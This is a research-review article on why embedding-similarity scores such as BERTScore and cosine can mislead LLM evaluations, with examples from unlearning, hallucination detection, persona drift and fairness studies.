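Even without ranking models, readers can misjudge a model's quality by taking a BERTScore near 0.9 as strong evidence that two texts have almost the same meaning. In the Reddit study, Qwen's answers had an average BERTScore recall of 0.887, but answers to the wrong questions averaged 0.870. With another encoder, a score near 0.9 could be much stronger evidence, as the user-story test by Ouf and colleagues showed.

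Comparing raw scores between datasets or pairs of models can also mislead. In *YESciEval*, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) had four language models answer scientific questions by summarizing abstracts, and measured how similar the answers were with eight metrics, including BERTScore. The answers were more alike on questions from 33 research fields than on biomedical questions, which D'Souza and colleagues attribute to the models' greater proficiency in fields such as computer science. They also found that Mistral's and Qwen's answers were especially similar, and suggest that the two models have overlapping training data.

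Other factors could explain the similarity scores. Each question in the mixed set came with five abstracts, while the biomedical questions came with 1 to 40. With more abstracts, two models have more material to select from, so their summaries can differ even if both are good. Two models' answers may also be similar because they share a format or are about the same length.

A derangement would test the second possibility. The evaluator would compare Mistral's answer to one question with Qwen's answer to another, and likewise for every other pair of models. If Mistral and Qwen still had an unusually high score, the similarity would come from their general style rather than from the content of their answers to each question. Even if their answers to the same question scored much higher than these mismatched answers, that would not show that the models had the same training data, because both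 were given the same abstracts.

### Should evaluators use specific criteria instead?

Developers of a particular application have good reason to object to generic similarity metrics. A similarity score combines everything that makes two texts alike, so it does not show what went wrong or whether the error matters to users. For example, the social workers in the study by Truong and colleagues preferred prompts about reflecting on a situation with a teacher to prompts that pushed for a direct solution. Both kinds can describe the same classroom in similar words, so a similarity score may not distinguish them.

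D'Souza and colleagues evaluate answers on nine separate criteria, such as correctness, completeness and conciseness. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 5 on every criterion and gives a rationale for each rating. Separate ratings can show that an answer is accurate but incomplete, which a single cosine similarity score can't do.

A judge with specific criteria can also be wrong. D'Souza and colleagues tested their judges by damaging answers on purpose, for instance by adding a sentence of unrelated sports news. Llama 3.1 8B still gave such answers more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. Training it on ratings of undamaged answers made it even more lenient, and further training on only damaged answers made it too harsh. Training on a mixture of both worked best, with ratings of around 1 for badly damaged answers and around 3 for slightly damaged ones.

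These results depend on what the researchers counted as a correct rating. They wanted a 1 for every badly damaged answer, but an accurate summary with one irrelevant sentence at the end arguably deserves a higher rating for correctness. The test shows that training can make a judge stricter about known kinds of damage, but it doesn't measure how well the judge ranks two ordinary answers.

Aynetdinov and Akbik point out that SemScore needs no prompt and no access to a proprietary model, which its owner may change at any time. An evaluator who stores the encoder and the references can repeat the evaluation later and get the same scores. That makes the metric an inexpensive way to notice large changes. To choose between two good models, the evaluator still needs people to compare a sample of the answers by the criteria that matter in the application, and should check whether the metric's rankings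 match theirs or merely track the length of the answers.

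## What goes wrong when safety evaluations use these scores?

Safety evaluations can reward useless or wrong outputs, and which outputs benefit depends on whether a high or a low similarity counts as success. If a model is supposed to forget an answer, a low similarity to that answer looks like success, and gibberish can achieve it. If answers should stay close to a safe reference or a source document, a stock refusal or a false statement about the right subject may score well. The effect of a high floor also depends on the direction of the score:

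| What the evaluation tests | Result that counts as good | Bad output that can pass | Effect of a high floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model forgotten an answer? | low similarity to the answer | gibberish | forgetting looks incomplete |
| Does the model respond safely? | high similarity to a safe reference | a blanket refusal | unsafe answers look safer |
| Does a source support the answer? | high similarity to the source | a false statement on the same subject | invented answers look supported |
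| Does the model keep its assigned character? | small distance from its earlier answers | the same answer every time | changes look small |

### Gibberish that counts as forgetting

Developers sometimes need to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a trained model. Unlearning methods do this without training a new model. Researchers usually test them with a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set of material the model should still know.

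Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, observe that most evaluations treat failure to reproduce the forgotten answer as success. These evaluations measure word overlap with the answer, embedding similarity to it, or the probability the model gives it. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) combines all three into a score called forget efficacy:

$$\text{forget efficacy}=1-\frac{\text{ROUGE-L}+\text{probability}+\text{cosine}}{3}$$

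Forget efficacy can be higher for a damaged model that writes nonsense than for one that answers sensibly and reveals nothing private. If the nonsense has a word overlap and probability of 0 and a cosine of 0.79, as gte-large gave in the keyboard-mashing example, its forget efficacy is 0.74. A sensible answer with invented values of 0.2 for overlap, 0.05 for probability and 0.85 for cosine gets only 0.63. An encoder with a low floor widens the gap. If the cosine is 0 for the nonsense and 0.6 for the sensible answer, the scores become 1 and 0.72. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* also measures the variety of words in the outputs, which would reveal a model that keeps repeating itself.

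*ReLearn* (2025) gives an example of the two kinds of output. When asked how fans can contact a certain person, a model that has properly forgotten her email address might suggest conventional electronic channels, while a badly damaged model answers "at at." An encoder would probably rate the sensible answer as more similar to the forgotten one, because both are about contacting someone, so the sensible answer would look like the worse result.

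Low scores do not guarantee that the private information is gone. In a case from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), unlearning lowered the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the new response still contained the sensitive key term. In another case, the model just repeated the word "always".

On the retain set, high similarity is good, so a high floor hides damage. *GRACE* (2026) measures a model's remaining usefulness with word overlap, probability and a cosine from gte-small, an encoder that can rate wrong answers as highly similar to the right ones. It combines the three with a harmonic mean, which greatly reduces the effect of the floor because it depends mostly on the lowest value. If overlap and probability both fall to 0.1 while the cosine stays at 0.78, the harmonic mean is 0.14, while an ordinary average would be 0.33.

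### A separate check for gibberish

Some studies measure text quality separately. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses token entropy, which is low when an output repeats a few tokens. This measure would catch "always always always" but probably not a string of different random words, which has high entropy. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) uses a language model to rate 200 responses per method on separate scales for naturalness and distance in meaning from the forgotten answer.

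Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, show how much such a check can matter. They removed four topics from language models one after another, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. They counted a fact as forgotten only if none of many differently worded questions brought it out. A language model judged both whether an answer revealed the fact and whether it was gibberish. The table gives percentages for two models:

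| Unlearning method | Llama: facts still revealed | Llama: gibberish answers | Ministral: facts still revealed | Ministral: gibberish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0.4 | 88 | 0.2 |
| GradDiff | 38 | 84.1 | 6 | 94.1 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 4 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 36 | 12.8 |
| PDU | 33 | 79.6 | 15 | 58.0 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.0 |

With Ministral, three methods leave 3 to 6 percent of the facts, so they seem almost equally good at forgetting. But one of them produces gibberish in 94 percent of its answers about the topics, another in 73 percent, and JensUn++ in none. The lack of gibberish from JensUn++ is unsurprising, because it is Peleg and colleagues' own method and they trained it to refuse politely.

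The gibberish check seems reliable. In a study with 14 participants, people and the judge disagreed on only 4 of 278 answers. But the check does not cover fluent falsehoods. Peleg and colleagues point out that some methods replace the forgotten fact with a harmful made-up claim about a real person, which would also have a low similarity to the original answer.

### Forgetting more than a retrained model

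Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for the stricter goal of making a model behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. By this standard, the lowest similarity is not always the best. A retrained model may still guess part of an answer or write something reasonable about the subject, so its answers overlap somewhat with the forgotten ones. A model that gives a blanket refusal pushes this overlap towards zero, so it scores better even though it behaves less like the retrained model.

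*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) supports this with results on TOFU, a benchmark that teaches a model facts about invented authors and then tests whether it can forget some of them. On a scale where a higher score means less remaining knowledge, the target was 0.31, the score of a model never trained on the facts to be forgotten. GradDiff scored 0.97 and SimNPO 0.32. Ranked by forgetting alone, GradDiff came first of eight methods and SimNPO sixth. When the ranking also included privacy and usefulness, SimNPO came first and GradDiff last. None of the paper's measures uses embeddings, but a cosine score that rewards low similarity would have the same weakness.

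The retrained model can serve as the null baseline for an embedding score. If its answers have an average cosine of 0.60 with the forgotten answers, an unlearned model that scores 0.58 is close to the target, and one that scores 0.10 has probably been damaged or trained to refuse. Retraining is practical for a small benchmark but rarely for a large commercial system. A developer who only wants the model to stop disclosing something doesn't need to match a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues accept that output measures are useful for checking disclosure, but they object to presenting the results as proof that the data no longer influence the model.

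### Blanket refusals

A blanket refusal can also win when high similarity to a safe reference counts as success. Suppose a test has 80 harmful requests, for which the reference is a refusal, and 20 harmless ones with ordinary answers as references. The cosines in this example are invented:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always gives a stock refusal | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
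| Model that refuses only harmful requests, in its own words | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The model that refuses everything scores higher because its wording matches the references and most of the requests are harmful. If the harmful requests and the rest are averaged separately and weighted equally, the result reverses, and that model scores 0.53 while the other scores 0.75.

No published safety evaluation appears to have used embeddings to score a blanket refusal against safe references, so how often such a refusal would score well is unknown. The closest evidence is from the chest X-ray study by Seibold and colleagues, in which giving the same normal report for every X-ray beat at least half of the systems on one test set.

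### The Semantic Illusion

Many systems answer questions from documents that they retrieve first. They can still hallucinate, which here means making a statement that the documents don't support. If supported answers were always more similar to the documents than unsupported ones, a similarity threshold could separate them. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a detector based on this idea. It averages three measures of suspicion:

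- 1 minus the highest cosine between the response and any of the documents, using the encoder BGE-base.
- 1 minus the support for the response's least supported sentence, according to an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another.
- The share of the response's content words with no similar word in the documents.

Sinha set the threshold with conformal prediction. The method collects hallucinated examples, sorts them by suspicion and places the threshold so that about 95 percent of them lie above it. If new hallucinations come from the same source as these examples, the detector will catch about 95 percent of them too. This procedure places no limit on false alarms, so the main result is how many faithful answers the detector wrongly flagged:

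| Dataset | Hallucinations in the dataset | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers to other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | errors in biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | errors in answers and summaries by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | false answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The perfect result on Natural Questions comes from an easy test. Sinha created the hallucinations by pairing each document with the answer to a different question on a similar topic, much like a derangement. The average suspicion score was 0.11 for faithful answers and 0.49 for swapped ones, and the two sets of scores didn't overlap.

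HaluEval pairs each true answer with a false one that ChatGPT wrote for the same question, so the two usually share a subject and many words. The average suspicion score was 0.30 for true answers and 0.33 for false ones, less than a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Catching 95 percent of the false answers required lowering the threshold to 0.06, which also flagged every true answer.

Lowering the target hardly helped. When the detector caught 80.6 percent of the HaluEval hallucinations, it still flagged 90.2 percent of the faithful answers, more than it would have by flagging 80.6 percent of all answers at random.

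The other two results are less precise. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 faithful answers and has a 95 percent interval of 77.2 to 94.5 percent. About 92 percent of the 238 WikiBio texts contain hallucinations, so at most about 19 are faithful.

Better encoders did not solve the problem. On HaluEval, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large also flagged every faithful answer. So did the entailment model when Sinha used it alone, so the failure is not specific to embeddings. A combination of two entailment models did better, catching 93.2 percent of hallucinations while flagging 57 percent of faithful answers, but that is still too many false alarms for most uses.

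Sinha also gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, the document and the response and asked whether the response was faithful. It wrongly flagged only 7 percent of the faithful HaluEval answers, but it caught 67 percent of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the embedding detector would wrongly flag 78 percent of the faithful answers at about the same catch rate. GPT-4o-mini is clearly better at that rate, but Sinha did not test how many faithful answers it would flag if it had to catch 95 percent of the hallucinations.

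### True and false answers on one topic

The similarity floor can't explain these failures, because every test used the same BGE-base encoder, and it worked perfectly when the false answers were about a different topic.

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, provides a more direct check with encoders whose scores are on very different levels. A person who was not an expert answered 212 questions from memory, without looking anything up, and Marín paired these false answers with correct ones of similar length. The test was whether the correct answer had a higher cosine with the question than the false one did, which happens half the time by chance. Marín ran the same test on a sample from HaluEval:

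| | all-mpnet-base-v2 | gte-small |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: average cosine between true and false answers | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| HaluEval: true answer ranked higher | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Person's answers: average cosine between true and false answers | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Person's answers: true answer ranked higher | 78.3% | 69.3% |

On HaluEval, the two encoders give the same pairs of answers very different scores. Despite this difference, both lose about 19 percentage points of accuracy when the false answers come from a person.

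The encoders' accuracy also depended on the kind of question. They ranked the true answer higher 87.8 percent of the time on questions about facts and mechanisms, but only 56.9 percent of the time on questions whose answers follow a fixed pattern, such as what a programming command does. Marín explains that a wrong description of a command keeps the usual sentence structure and technical terms, while a wrong account of gene editing may use vocabulary from another part of biology. All the false answers came from one person, so these percentages may not hold for other people or for language models.

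Marín succeeded on HaluEval where Sinha failed, but their tests compared different texts. In a larger test with another encoder, the cosine between question and answer separated true from false answers with an area under the curve of 0.941. Sinha compared answers with the source document instead. The wording of the false answers may also make them easier to detect, because ChatGPT was told to write something false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer and that simple length statistics often detect hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do. A method may therefore score well on this benchmark without measuring whether answers are true.

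Elsewhere, cosine similarity can do worse than guessing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Marín measured an area under the curve of 0.365, so false answers were usually closer to the question than truthful ones. Cosine similarity also did worse than chance in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, which reports that word overlap was hardly better, at 0.42.

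*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) shows the same problem on a much larger scale. The study asked models about particular people and used a language model to judge whether each answer showed real knowledge of the person. Excluding refusals, the average cosine with a correct biography was 0.88 for the 84,518 answers that showed real knowledge and 0.80 for the 43,831 that did not. The two groups' scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist can closely resemble the true one because it is still about computer science.

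### Spread among several answers

Embeddings can nevertheless help predict factual errors when the comparison is between several answers to the same prompt. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025), in *Embedding Trust*, measured how widely such answers spread, a property they call semantic isotropy. They sampled *N* answers, embedded them and put the cosines between all pairs into a table with *N* rows and columns. The eigenvalues of this table, divided by *N*, are *N* numbers λ₁ to λ_N that add up to 1. Each gives the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of *N* perpendicular directions. The score is

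$$I=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

The score is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are all at right angles to each other. For ten answers, it is 0.22 if every pair has a cosine of 0.9 and 0.38 if every pair has a cosine of 0.8.

Bhardwaj and colleagues asked three language models for texts of about 500 words on 1,182 subjects. GPT-4.1 Mini checked the statements in each text against Wikipedia, and the researchers measured factuality as the share of statements that were true. Factuality tended to be lower on subjects where a model's texts were more spread out. For Phi-3.5 Mini on subjects from a trivia dataset, the spread explained 27 to 43 percent of the variation in factuality, depending on the encoder. The spread predicted factuality better than the existing methods they compared it with, and six to eight texts per subject were enough.

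The result was much weaker for GPT-4.1 Mini's own answers on the trivia subjects, where even the best encoder explained just over 10 percent. On a set of biographies, the method worked better for GPT-4.1 Mini than for the two smaller models. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore suspect that the weak trivia result comes from peculiarities of the dataset rather than the model's greater ability.

A single cosine between a statement and a source can detect a false statement only if the encoder represents the difference between true and false. The spread of a model's answers to the same question only requires the encoder to represent differences between those answers. If the model has learned when someone was born, its answers will mostly give the same date, but if it hasn't, they may give several.

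The compared answers also all come from one model, respond to one prompt and pass through one encoder, so they share most of their topic and style. Any constant contribution from the encoder raises the cosines for every subject and leaves the subjects in the same order, but it changes the score itself. If the answers have cosines of 0.6 and a shared direction raises them to 0.9, the spread falls from 0.63 to 0.22, so a threshold chosen for one encoder won't suit another.

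The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model repeats the same misconception in every answer, the spread is small and the answers look reliable. A system that always returns "the the" would get a perfect score of 0. The score also applies to a whole set of answers, so it can suggest that a subject needs checking but can't show which statement is false.

### Persona drift

Developers often give a language model a persona, such as a worried student who wants advice, and need to know whether the model keeps to it during a long conversation. Luo and Laban measured this with an embedding distance. In *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), they asked the model questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and repeated them later. The drift at turn *t* is

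$$\text{drift}_t=1-\cos(\mathbf{a}_0,\mathbf{a}_t)$$

where **a**₀ and **a**ₜ are the embeddings of the first answer and the later one.

If an encoder's floor is 0.7, replacing the later answer with unrelated text would give an average drift of only 0.3. A drift of 0.15 is therefore half of what a complete change of subject would produce, although it sounds small. Dividing the drift by 1 minus the floor corrects this, as rescaling does for BERTScore, and gives unrelated text an average rescaled drift of 1.

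The most useful floor here would be the similarity between answers that different personas give to the same question. A model that has fully switched personas would still talk about its concerns when asked about them, so its answer would be more similar to the original persona's answer than random text would be.

Luo and Laban tested a new way of presenting the conversation history that labels each message as the model's own or its partner's. It reduced average drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the type of question. They give no null baseline for drift, so it is hard to judge how much these reductions matter in practice. Elsewhere in the study, conversations by different personas were about 0.5 apart, but those embeddings represent everything a persona wrote in a conversation, so the distances may not apply to short answers.

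Another measure in the same study suggests that a small change in drift can accompany a large change in behavior. Luo and Laban also looked for echoing, where a model adopts its partner's role. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini talked to each other, human annotators found echoing in 82 percent of conversations with the ordinary history and in none with the new one, but drift fell by only 0.024 to 0.042. The two measures capture different things, since a model may slip out of its role in conversation and still describe its persona correctly when asked. An evaluator who saw only the drift scores could easily have missed the echoing.

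### Baselines for fairness and consistency

Embedding-similarity scores can also test whether a model treats people differently. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) puts the same questions to a model on behalf of 100 invented people and averages the cosine similarities between the answers. It calls the average over all the tested models, 0.8555, an "industry baseline". Comparing a model's score with this average shows whether the model is more or less consistent than its competitors. But the average is not a null baseline, because it doesn't show how similar answers to different questions would be, or how much the answers vary when the same person asks the same question twice.

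Other studies include such comparisons. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) repeated identical prompts to see how much a chatbot's recommendations vary by chance. It used Jaccard overlap, the number of brands two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Repeating the same prompt gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, and changing the persona lowered it to 0.22 to 0.35. Without the repeated prompts, a reader might attribute all of the difference between lists to the persona, when much of it is chance variation.

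*PersonaScienceBench* (2026) applies this idea to embeddings. It takes the average cosine distance between answers given under two personas and subtracts the average distance between answers given under the same persona. A permutation test then randomly swaps the two persona labels within each question 10,000 times. If the persona has no effect, the swaps make no systematic difference, regardless of the encoder's floor. A significant result may still reflect only a difference in writing style, as *PersonaScienceBench* acknowledges.

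*DRIFTLENS* (2026) studies whether stored information about a user changes a model's reasoning, and it uses two controls. The negative control puts meaningless filler, spaces or punctuation in front of the question, which should cause no drift. The positive control adds a major life event, which should cause a lot. Evaluators can then compare the effect of an ordinary detail about the user with both. A drift score that responds as strongly to extra punctuation as to a personal detail is not measuring whether that detail changes the model's reasoning.

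### Counting wrong safety rankings

No published study appears to count how often embedding similarity ranks models wrongly on safety. In the nearest equivalent, Dorna and colleagues tested twelve other unlearning metrics. They trained 30 models on the facts in a forget set and 30 on similar material without those facts, so they knew which models had the knowledge. For each metric, they calculated the area under the curve. If one model is taken from each group, there are 900 pairs, and the area is the share of them in which the model with the knowledge gets the higher score.

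ROUGE, which measures word overlap, scored 0.79, so it put about 21 percent of the pairs in the wrong order. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to correct and incorrect answers, got about 5 percent wrong. The models were all versions of one small Llama model, so these error rates may not apply to others.

There is also evidence that the choice of metric can matter very little. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) used keywords, embedding cosines and a language model judge to measure how much forgotten content models reproduced, and the correlations between the three measures were all above 0.99. This is good evidence that cosines can track large changes in how much a model reveals. But a Pearson correlation ignores any constant offset, so it doesn't show that a particular cosine means the content is gone. Agreement about leaked content also doesn't show that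 the measures can distinguish gibberish from a sensible answer that leaks nothing.

Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 models from their study, including those with known training data. Researchers could score those models' answers with several encoders to measure the missing error rate for embedding similarity, at least for this type of unlearning.
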